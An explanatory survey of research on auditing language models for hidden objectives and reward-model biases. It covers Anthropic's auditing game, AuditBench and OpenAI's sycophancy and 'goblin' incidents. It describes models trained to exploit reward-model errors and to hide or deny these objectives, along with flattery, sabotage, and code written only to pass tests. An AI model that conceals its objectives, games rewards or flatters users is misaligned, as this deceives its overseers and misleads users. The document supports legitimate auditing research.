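Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a test in which people investigated a language model trained to have a hidden objective. Researchers wrote a list of 52 fictional errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented these errors as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, along with new errors that it encountered only during testing. The only thing these behaviours have in common is that the model had learned that reward models score them highly. Anthropic therefore describes the model's objective as pleasing reward models. The researchers also trained it never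 to admit to this objective.

No ordinary rubric has a criterion for chocolate in omelettes, and a rubric that did would describe only one of the 52 behaviours. The auditors therefore had to find a reason that explained all of them.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. After a period of open-ended work, each team learned of one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the others. The three teams with access to a sample of the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had none, failed. The successful teams found the small set of documents about reward model errors and could then read the full list or ask the model for it.

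One researcher on the best-performing team used a sparse autoencoder to find these documents in 90 minutes. The team gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features until they found one that responded to text about reward model biases.

Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for text similar to that sentence worked just as well. The sparse autoencoder was more useful when the investigation started from a symptom. Searching the data with a chocolate omelette recipe found only more recipes, but some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were about reward model biases. Turning those features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

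The game is weak evidence about which kind of access matters. If one of the four teams was going to fail for unrelated reasons, there was a one in four chance it would be the team without data. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. It also points out that real training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains what is wrong with the model.

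People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents built to play it repeatedly. A single agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools tended to fix on an early hypothesis and solved the game only 13% of the time. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Ten independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would include a correct answer 75% of the time, but somebody would still have to recognise it. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agent, so these figures may be too high.

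### A replication that chatting couldn't solve

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B. (A "model organism" is a model with a planted problem.) Before the researchers trained the model to hide its objective, an automated interviewer could get it to mention reward model biases. After that training, the model almost never mentioned them, even when the interviewer was given the hidden objective.

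Two less direct methods also failed. One has the model write the user's next message, and the other has it continue a third-person description of an assistant that behaves strangely. On Anthropic's original model, these had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively. Both rates fell to nearly zero on the new model, so a method's recall depends partly on how the experimenters planted and hid the objective.

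The researchers then used a publicly available sparse autoencoder for Llama. They added up each feature's activation over the prompts they had used to train the model, and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. Feature 30277 was active where the model exploited a bias, for example by adding unnecessary decimal places, recommending films or telling users to vote. It was also active on the training documents about reward model biases.

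An auditor who didn't already know the objective might not have recognised this feature. In the original Llama model, it responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms, and also to text about machine learning. It could easily have been labelled something like "technical content". Sheshadri and colleagues didn't run an auditing game on this model, so they don't know whether finding the feature would have led anyone to the objective.

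### AuditBench

One planted objective can't show how well a method works in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, are obvious in conversation. Others appear only in certain contexts. One model praises everything Anthropic researchers show it but treats other users normally, and another slips messages about AI welfare into its output when the context suggests it is generating training data.

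To plant each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, meaning not to state the hidden behaviour. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession gave 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, without the training against confession, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for models trained on conversations. The stronger method of training against confession reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

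An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers compared 13 sets of tools, running the agent 16 times per model with each set, for a total of 896 runs per set. The table gives some of the results.

| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion on many prompts (the model continues plain text outside a chat) | 58.0% |
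| User sampling on many prompts (the model writes the user's messages) | 53.2% |
| Prefilling on many prompts (the agent fixes the start of the model's response) | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Any one of the same three methods, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries and transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering (changing activations to make responses more honest) | 22.3% |

The first three methods work well only when a helper model writes many varied prompts for them. When the agent had to write its own prompts, it never used text completion in two thirds of the runs where that method was available. User sampling on many prompts was especially good at finding the model that favours Anthropic's researchers. When that model wrote users' messages, the users claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the agent a hypothesis to test.

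Petri is the closest of these tools to a fixed list. It runs conversations based on 106 scenarios written in advance, many of them about opportunities for sabotage. Its results helped the agent find some behaviours but drew attention away from others. Given these results, the agent identified models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but identified models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37, down from 60. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation.

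Agents also missed behaviours that their tools had revealed. Petri's summaries directly described one hidden behaviour, becoming far more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but agents mistook it for sycophancy, a more familiar category. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, because a tool can produce good evidence without improving the agent's answer. Honesty steering did worse than no tool, partly because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

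### How much success with planted objectives proves

The agent succeeds on an AuditBench model if any one of its ten guesses is right, so its 58% success rate is not the share of its claims that are true. At least six of the 14 behaviours are familiar faults: flattery, deferring to mistaken users, self-promotion, encouraging emotional attachment, inventing citations, and writing code that only passes the tests. If the scoring accepted general descriptions, ten fixed guesses that included these six would succeed on 43% of the models without anyone talking to them, which is more than the agent achieved with ordinary chat. Those six are easy to pick after seeing the answers, but a specialist might have guessed several of them beforehand.

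Including clean models in a test can show how often an auditor raises a false alarm. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested two clean models alongside three that had learned to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither clean model. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behaviour, and two clean models are very few. An auditor who wrongly flagged half of all clean models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

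The way experimenters plant a behaviour can also make it easier to find. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of runs with AuditBench models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. With models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, it succeeded on 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. A document that describes a behaviour gives the model a verbal description that the auditor can try to extract. When a policy picks up an objective from a reward model, the training data normally contains no such description.

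Planting may also change other things about a model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that experimenters should check both whether the model shows the planted behaviour and whether it keeps the original's general abilities. By its account, the paper on Anthropic's auditing game reported only how often the behaviour occurred. If planting noticeably damages a model, an auditor may find the damage instead of the objective.

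The most serious difference is that experimenters usually plant a single objective that is easy to name. They start with a description, train the model to match it, and count the search as successful if it recovers the description. Natural training can reward many properties at once, some weakly, some correlated with others, and perhaps some that no short phrase describes. None of these tests plants a weak objective that is correlated with a strong one, which is the case where a good fit is most misleading. A useful test would plant detail with a weight of 0.6 and permissiveness with a weight of 0.08, make the two correlated, and measure how often each search reports permissiveness.

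Natural objectives could be easier to find than planted ones in one respect, because models have not been trained to hide most of them. For example, a reward model's preference for long answers shows up in any comparison of answer lengths.

Researchers can also test a method on known natural behaviours. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a small share of a model's adjustable parameters on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the tendency should learn the behaviour more easily. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B, but the researchers had chosen models that showed their behaviour clearly.

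They then tried it on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. When they trained only 5% of the model's parameters, its level of false claims was 64% of the level with all parameters trained. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was 0%. This is encouraging evidence that a method tested on planted behaviours can also work on natural ones. But the method needs examples of the behaviour in advance, so it can only check for behaviours that researchers already suspect. An earlier search had found the false claims about code, and the researchers treated the other two behaviours as absent because that search hadn't found them.

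## Testing explanations by changing the response

An analyst who suspects that a reward model scores friendly answers higher can make an answer friendlier and check whether its score rises. This is causal validation by editing, and the difficulty is changing only one attribute of the text.

### The effect of one attribute

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) defines the effect of an attribute as the average difference in reward between responses that have it and otherwise identical versions that lack it.

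Comparing the average reward of existing responses with and without an attribute doesn't measure the attribute's effect on the reward. If the negative film reviews in a dataset also have more typing errors, a reward model that penalises errors will seem to penalise negativity.

The effect can also depend on which responses the analyst starts from. Removing a safety warning from advice about medicines may lower the reward more than adding one to a recipe raises it. Reber and colleagues therefore estimate the effect separately for responses with and without the attribute, then average the two estimates, weighting each by the number of responses in its group.

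A dataset contains only one version of each response, so researchers have to create the other. Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o, with instructions to change the attribute "but change *nothing* else", but it often made other changes too. When it lengthened an answer about the advantages of solid-state drives, it also tidied the text, such as by correcting "ssd's" to "SSDs". ArmoRM's score rose from 0.134 to 0.174. When GPT-4o then shortened the new version, the score fell only to 0.163, so most of the increase probably came from something other than length.

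GPT-4o sometimes answered a question that it was supposed to rewrite. It also had to change the sentiment of a question about folding clothes that had no clear sentiment, and rewrote it to ask whether the user wanted the clothes "annoyingly the same size".

### Rewriting twice

In RATE (rewrite-based attribute treatment estimator), an editor changes an attribute of a text and then changes it back. The analyst compares these two edited versions, rather than an edited text with an unedited one, because both should contain the other changes the editor tends to make.

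Let $y^{+}$ be a response after the editor adds the attribute, and $y^{+-}$ the same response after the editor takes it out again. For responses that had the attribute to begin with, $y^{-}$ and $y^{-+}$ are the versions after removing it and after putting it back. With $n$ responses in total, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_{\text{without}} \big[r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{+-})\big] + \sum_{\text{with}} \big[r(x,y^{-+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big]\Big)$$

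Suppose a friendly tone adds 0.5 to the reward and typing errors subtract 1. Both responses below initially contain typing errors, which the editor always corrects.

| | Unfriendly response | Friendly response |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Score after the first rewrite | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Score after the second rewrite | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Effect of friendliness from one rewrite | 3.5 − 2.0 = 1.5 | 2.5 − 3.0 = −0.5 |
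| Effect of friendliness from RATE | 3.5 − 3.0 = 0.5 | 3.5 − 3.0 = 0.5 |

The two single-rewrite estimates are both wrong, but their average of 0.5 is correct. Using a single rewrite therefore still gives the correct average if the dataset has equal numbers of both kinds of response and both kinds have equally many errors. The average is misleading when the editor has more to correct in one kind than in the other.

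Reber and colleagues created that situation on purpose. They added typing errors only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured the effect of beginning with a vowel, which should be about zero. One garbled review scored −7.6, and GPT-4o's first and second rewrites of it both scored −5.6. A single rewrite would suggest that the initial vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while RATE gives zero. As the researchers added more errors, the single-rewrite estimate and the plain comparison of averages became more negative, but RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

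The proof that RATE is unbiased assumes that the editor's unwanted changes follow the same pattern in both directions, and that they add the same amount to the reward whether or not the attribute is present. One printed example seems to break the first assumption. To make an answer about a criminal justice degree more negative, GPT-4o replaced what the degree "is able to" do with what it "is unable to" do. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the answer positive again. RATE counts the whole difference as an effect of sentiment, although the facts changed too, because rewriting twice cancels only the changes that the second rewrite leaves in the text.

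The correction makes a large difference on real reward models. Reber and colleagues give ArmoRM's scores for eight randomly chosen edits to length. Averaged over the eight, the estimated gain from a longer answer is 0.019 with single rewrites and 0.002 with RATE. Eight examples are weak evidence, but across several reward models RATE also gave much smaller effects for length than the plain comparison. They suggest that the well-known bias towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of careless measurement. The correction is also cheap, at about $60 for rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice.

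### Five biases that researchers had already named

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used RATE's double rewrites to study five suspected biases: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each one they took 100 questions and produced pairs of responses in which one version had much more of the attribute. Three people judged each pair. The researchers then calculated two rates for four reward models and three LLM judges:

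- **Skew** is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the inflated version.
- **Miscalibration** is the share of pairs in which the model disagrees with the majority of the human judges.

Models preferred the inflated version in more than 60% of pairs and disagreed with people in about 40%, but the results varied widely by attribute. The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but the reward models' miscalibration was lowest for lists, at 12.6%, because people liked the lists too. It was above 50% for jargon and vagueness. An edit can therefore show that a reward model responds to an attribute, but deciding whether the response is a fault requires a separate judgement about what people want.

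Sycophancy shows why the researchers needed both rates. The reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did, but their choices differed from people's in 40.6% of pairs, so the two groups often chose flattery in different pairs. Two judges who each chose the flattering version at random half the time would disagree in 50% of pairs. Part of the disagreement may come from the scoring, since the formula counts a majority vote for a tie as a vote for the plain version.

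Bharadwaj and colleagues traced some of the biases to the reward models' training data, using a sample of 2,500 comparisons. When only one of two responses used a list, annotators had preferred that response 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. Jargon may have come with better content in those comparisons. People liked it less in the edited pairs, where only the jargon differed.

The researchers then tried to remove the biases. They took comparisons in which neither response showed the bias, rewrote the rejected response to add it, and trained the reward models to keep preferring the chosen response. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose for lists (to 17.3%) and sycophancy (to 44.4%). The reward models had not overvalued lists or sycophancy before, so the training overcorrected.

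Overcorrection has also affected published reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models preferred correct answers to school maths problems over a wrong answer of about 184 words. The correct answers were either short (171 words on average) or long (477). An older model preferred the correct answer more often when it was long, but several of the newest did so less often, apparently because their developers had trained them not to favour length.

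### Training a model to write explanations that pass

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested attributes that they had chosen beforehand. He and colleagues combined editing with open-ended discovery in RewardExplainer, which trains a small language model to propose its own reasons for a reward model's choices. The training has three stages:

1. GPT-4o writes explanations for 4,825 pairs of responses, and the small model, the explainer, learns to imitate them.
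2. The explainer writes several sets of explanations for each of 4,000 further pairs. An editing model tests every explanation twice. ADD puts the behaviour into the lower-scored response, and REMOVE takes it out of the higher-scored one.
3. The explainer trains on the results with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that makes preferred outputs more likely and rejected outputs less likely without a separate reward model. Explanations that pass both tests are the preferred outputs, and an equal number of the others are the rejected ones.

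An explanation $m$ passes if both edits move the reward in the expected direction:

$$r(x, y^{L}_{+m}) > r(x, y^{L}) \quad\text{and}\quad r(x, y^{H}_{-m}) < r(x, y^{H})$$

where $y^L$ and $y^H$ are the lower- and higher-scored responses. Before each edit, a language model looks for short phrases that show the behaviour. It drops the explanation if the behaviour isn't clearly stronger in the higher-scored response. The editor then works around those phrases, which should keep its changes small.

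The table gives the share of explanations that passed both tests on 300 new pairs. The contrastive explanations are attributes that GPT-4o chose from Jiang and colleagues' fixed list, three for each pair.

| Source of the explanations | FsfairX | Skywork-V2 (1.7B) | RM-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations | 21.1% | 23.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 35.0% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-4B after imitating GPT-4o | 32.3% | 27.1% | 38.0% |
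| Qwen3-4B after training on the edit results | 48.4% | 41.4% | 42.9% |

Training on the results of edits helped, with gains of 16 points for FsfairX and 5 for RM-Mistral. But for every reward model, more than half of the explanations still failed at least one test.

The comparison with the fixed list is harder to interpret. For FsfairX, only 27.4% of the contrastive explanations passed ADD. If the edits had moved the reward up or down at random, about half would have passed, so many probably failed because the editing step couldn't use them. "Clarity" is a vaguer instruction to an editor than "presents the answer in a cleaner, more organized format", so the gap between 21% and 48% partly reflects how easily an editor can act on the wording. Being easier to act on is an advantage of specific explanations, but the gap doesn't show that the attributes on the fixed list had no effect.

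The explainer also trained on the same kind of test that produced its score. He and colleagues evaluated it with new pairs and a different editing model, so it can't have memorised the answers, but it may still have learned which sorts of explanation tend to pass. In a second measure, an LLM judge read one explanation at a time and guessed which response the reward model had preferred. For the reward model FsfairX, the judge was right 91.6% of the time with the explainer's explanations and 74.6% with GPT-4o's. This is only a partial check, because an explanation can point to the preferred response without giving the reason it was preferred.

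### What a pass means

Passing the test depends only on the direction of the change, not its size. The test also compares each edited response with the original, without the second rewrite that RATE uses.

Requiring both edits to work protects against some errors. If the editor always tidies the text and tidiness raises the reward, an attribute with no effect will pass ADD and fail REMOVE. But the same tidying can make a true explanation fail. In the invented example above, removing friendliness raises the score from 2.5 to 3.0 because the editor also fixes the typing errors. Friendliness would fail REMOVE even though friendliness itself raises the reward, so some of the explanations that failed may have been correct.

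False passes come from side effects that reverse when the edit is reversed. Adding an explanation, a caveat or an example makes a response longer, and removing it makes the response shorter. If a reward model gives longer responses higher scores, all three could pass both tests because of length alone. RATE wouldn't correct this either.

In one printed example, the prompt is "Why can cattle fly?" and the explanation is that the reward model gives higher scores to responses that answer directly before giving any background. The lower-scored response contradicted itself, saying that cattle had "wings or the ability to fly" and then denying that they could fly naturally. The ADD edit put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the score rose from 0.297 to 3.031. This made the response more direct, but also made it much clearer that the answer was no. The REMOVE edit tests the explanation better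 because it kept the correct answer and moved it after the background. The score fell from 7.062 to 5.750, about half the change that the ADD edit produced.

Explanations that pass the test don't together describe the whole reward model. He et al. merged the explanations for 100 pairs into 15 general preferences of RM-Mistral-7B. These included a preference for plain answers without digressions and another for answers that go beyond the question to add background and wider implications. The model may have both preferences in different contexts, but without weights or conditions, a developer can't predict which will prevail.

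### Repairing a reward model with discovered biases

He and colleagues also used the explainer to look for faults. They kept explanations that passed both tests in cases where the reward model disagreed with human annotators, and GPT-5.5 merged these into a short list. For RM-Mistral-7B, the list had six biases:

- padding
- polished, prestigious language
- repeating the user's own details back to them
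- broadening the scope of the answer
- decisive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

The search was partly guided. The prompt for GPT-4o's original explanations gave examples of possible shortcuts, including unnecessary length, redundancy, "prestige language" and confidence, and at least three of the six biases closely match those examples. The explainer's training data also included Bharadwaj and colleagues' edited pairs, which exaggerate five known biases. The biases involving repeating the user's details and quantifying uncertainty are better evidence that the method can find biases that nobody suggested.

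To repair the reward models, the researchers added each bias to rejected responses and trained the models to keep rejecting them. Half of the training data was these pairs and half was ordinary comparisons. As a control, they trained the same models on an equal amount of ordinary comparisons alone. The table shows accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests whether a reward model resists superficially attractive responses.

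| Reward model | Before | Ordinary data only | With discovered biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-V2 (1.7B) | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Ordinary data alone produced 60–71% of the improvement. The discovered biases contributed more on a second test, JudgeBiasBench, where they raised FsfairX's accuracy by a further 5.3 points and RM-Mistral's by 4.4, but Skywork's by only 0.3. The explanations therefore seem useful for at least two of the models. The experiment had no control reward model trained against a standard list of biases, such as Bharadwaj and colleagues' five, so the results don't show that discovering the biases worked better than using a standard list.

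### Edits as training data

A developer who trains against a list of biases will leave any unlisted bias in place. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces CROME, a method meant to avoid this by listing what makes an answer good instead. A language model reads the question and names the attributes that ought to determine quality, such as accuracy and relevance. It then edits answers to make them better or worse on one attribute at a time, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

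CROME also needs examples of differences that shouldn't matter. It takes two answers to one question, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels the result a tie. Neither answer is relevant any more, so a reward model that still prefers one must be responding to something else, such as length or layout. Nobody has to name that something. The loss combines both kinds of example:

$$-\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log\sigma(\Delta) \;-\; \lambda\sum_{\text{ties}} \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

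where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the ties. A tie contributes least, 0.69, when the scores are equal. If they differ by 2, it contributes 1.13.

The accuracy of a reward model based on Gemma-2-9B rose from 79.1% to 85.5% on RewardBench. It rose from 61.5% to 69.8% on reWordBench, which alters the same comparisons with paraphrases, typing errors and other changes that should preserve their meaning. Accuracy on held-out comparisons from the original training set went from 74.6% to 74.0%, so that test alone would not have shown any benefit.

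The ties are risky because some qualities matter whatever the question is. If one of the two answers contains dangerous instructions, a tie teaches the reward model to ignore them. This doesn't seem to have caused serious damage, since accuracy on RewardBench's safety comparisons rose from 69.3% to 84.1%. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the edits are imperfect and that CROME may not protect against entirely new kinds of superficial attribute. CROME also isn't a method of explanation, because the list describes what the developers wanted the model to reward, and the finished model could still reward other things.

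### What an edit can't find

Editing a response can support or refute a claim only about an attribute that somebody has already named, so validating every item on a fixed list doesn't reveal what the list is missing. Fein and colleagues report two biases that they describe as new: a preference based on the order of answers, and a preference for or against the writing styles of particular language models. Even perfect edits for Bharadwaj and colleagues' five attributes would not have revealed either bias.

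In the earlier example with a reward of $0.6d + 0.3p$, a regression on detail alone gave detail a weight of 0.75 because it left out permissiveness. An edit that raises detail by one standard deviation and changes nothing else raises the reward by 0.6, so editing corrects the weight. The analyst now knows the effect of detail but still doesn't know that permissiveness matters.

The gap between the two figures is a warning, though. By the formulas for omitted-variable bias, the gap is $\gamma\rho$ and the residual variance is $\gamma^2(1-\rho^2)$, where $\gamma$ is the missing weight and $\rho$ the correlation, so

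$$\text{gap}^2 + \text{residual variance} = \gamma^2$$

Here that is 0.0225 + 0.0675 = 0.09, which gives the correct weight of 0.3. With perfect edits and perfect scores, the analyst could work out how much the missing objective counts, even when correlation hides most of it from the regression. In practice, mistakes by the editor and the judge would affect both terms, and the analyst could not tell several missing objectives apart. Reber and colleagues found gaps between plain comparisons and RATE that could be a starting point for this check, although they use the gaps to criticise the plain comparisons. The analyst would still have to search for what the missing objective is.

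### From the reward model to the policy

A correct explanation of a reward model may not describe the language model trained with it. Reber and colleagues say it is unclear how a reward model's sensitivity to an attribute carries over to a policy's behaviour. The policy may never produce the rewarded behaviour, or it may learn an easier way to earn the same reward.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, provide some evidence on how well changes to a reward model carry over to the policy trained with it. They altered reward models in several ways, used each version to label responses to 60,000 prompts, and trained language models on the labels with DPO. One version subtracted a penalty for length. With FsfairX, the penalty raised accuracy by 7.2 points on comparisons where the better response was the shorter one,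 and the Llama model trained on its labels wrote answers that were 21% shorter. With a smaller reward model, GRM, accuracy on such comparisons rose by only 1.7 points, but the trained model's answers became 28% shorter. The penalty shortened the policy's answers in both cases, but the size of its effect on the reward model was a poor guide to the size of its effect on the policy.

Overall accuracy was also a poor guide to which reward model's labels would train the better chat model. A reward model with 70 billion parameters scored 96.6% on RewardBench, while GRM scored 89.1% after the researchers suppressed the neurons most closely associated with five biases. But the Llama model trained on GRM's labels did slightly better than the one trained on the 70-billion-parameter model's labels, both on AlpacaEval, with or without adjusting for length, and on MT-Bench, another test of chat quality.

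An analyst therefore also needs evidence from the policy, such as a count of how often the behaviour appears before and after training. Showing that the reward caused the change requires retraining, as in Chen and colleagues' study.

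## Unlisted behaviours found in deployed models

Developers sometimes learn only after release that a model does something none of their tests measured. OpenAI has documented three such cases in ChatGPT: a habit of mentioning goblins, an update that made the model flatter users, and pretending to search the web. These cases show that omissions happen in practice and can have serious consequences. They can't show how often, because unnoticed behaviours go unreported. The reported cases are probably also the more conspicuous ones. A mention of goblins in an answer about spreadsheets is easy to spot, but slightly more confident wording across millions of answers could go unseen.

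### The goblins

ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model. The "Nerdy" option had a system prompt (instructions the model receives before the conversation) asking for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. OpenAI also used a reward signal in training to encourage this personality. Along with the intended style, the models learned to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors increasingly often, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

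No evaluation flagged this behaviour. OpenAI contrasts it with ordinary bugs, which show up as a falling test score or a jump in a training metric. A rubric for the Nerdy personality might well have made the behaviour worse, because a judge scoring playfulness would probably give "a little goblin" full marks.

After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its responses for specific verbal tics. The check included "goblin" and "gremlin" because a safety researcher had seen a few uses of them and asked for the words to be included. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175%, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. A simple word count was enough to detect the increase, but only once somebody had suggested which words to count. The increase didn't seem alarming, and OpenAI found the first clue to its cause only after GPT-5.4,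 when staff and users noticed a larger increase.

One clue was that Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". An average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as an average response without it. The system prompt asked for playful language, which could explain part of this difference, but not why the numbers rose from one model to the next.

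OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the reward scores of training responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those of responses to the same task that didn't. The Nerdy reward stood out because it scored the responses with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

This comparison is weaker evidence than editing a response and scoring it again. Because the responses are to the same task, the score difference can't come from some tasks both inviting creature metaphors and earning high scores. But the responses can differ in other ways, and those with goblins may have been more playful throughout. Suppose playful responses score 1 point more than plain ones and the word "goblin" adds nothing. If 80% of the responses with goblins are playful and only 30% of the others are, the responses with goblins will still score 0.5 points higher on average. To separate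 the two explanations, OpenAI could replace the goblin with an equally playful phrase that doesn't mention a creature and score the response again, but it doesn't report a test of this kind.

OpenAI's account contains two explanations for the creature metaphors. The company says it unknowingly rewarded them especially highly, but its step-by-step description begins with a reward for playful style and adds that some of the rewarded examples contained the tic. If the reward responded only to playfulness, a developer who filtered out goblins but kept the reward could end up with another tic. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the training data for creature words, which should help in either case.

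OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the habit had spread. One likely route is that developers reuse a model's responses as examples for later training. When OpenAI searched the training examples for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Still, something else in training could have raised both rates. Training a model without the Nerdy reward would have tested this directly.

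The harm was slight, but OpenAI found the cause only after GPT-5.5 had started training. GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress the words.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A year earlier, OpenAI had released an update to GPT-4o that did more serious damage, and had withdrawn it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests OpenAI had run. Offline evaluations covered maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Safety evaluations dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Expert testers talked to the model, and OpenAI gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test and recorded how they reacted.

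The update's offline scores generally looked good, especially for behaviour, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. But no evaluation in the deployment process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had research projects on related subjects, such as emotional reliance, and hadn't yet made them part of that process.

Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The update had good scores, and OpenAI chose to release it despite the testers' vague impression.

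The updated GPT‑4o flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the update, gives ChatGPT's audience as 500 million people a week. OpenAI's later account raises concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, but doesn't measure how much harm the update did.

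The cause is less certain than in the goblin case. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that several changes had each looked beneficial on their own but may have encouraged sycophancy when combined. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose the reward is a weighted average of the main signal and user ratings, and a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a plain one on the main signal but 2 points higher on user ratings.

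| Weight on the main signal | Weight on user ratings | Effect of flattery on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.2 |

Flattery doesn't increase the model's reward when 0.2 of the weight is moved to user ratings, but it does when another 0.2 is moved, so a developer who tested each change separately would see nothing wrong. This makes OpenAI's explanation plausible, but OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model without the new signal, which would show whether that signal caused the flattery.

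The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because it also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, training on those ratings will make a model more flattering, and the model will then score well in the test. Testing with more users would have reduced random error but not this bias.

Sycophancy was already a known risk. Sharma and colleagues had studied it in 2023, OpenAI had discussed it internally for some time, and OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. It was missing only from the list of criteria that governed deployment. A fixed list that included it would probably have caught the update, and OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to the process. The same remedy wouldn't have worked for the goblins, since nobody had a reason to write a test for them.

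OpenAI also said that it would let testers' negative impressions of a model's behaviour block a release, even when the numbers looked good. In this case the testers were right. But OpenAI doesn't say how often testers have felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless, so it is hard to know how much weight to give their unease.

### Replaying real conversations

Since then, OpenAI has tried to find unexpected behaviours before release by testing new models on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

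1. Take a random sample of conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next response.
3. Run an automated audit of the responses to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Add anything important to a fixed list of categories, and have an LLM judge count how often each one occurs.
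5. After release, repeat the count on real traffic to see whether the forecasts were right.

The method uses a fixed list of categories for measurement and an open-ended search to extend the list. The list for GPT-5.4 had 20 categories, including hate, self-harm and lying about tools. The misalignment categories were refined from those in a December 2025 post on "production evaluations" by Williams, Raymond and Carroll.

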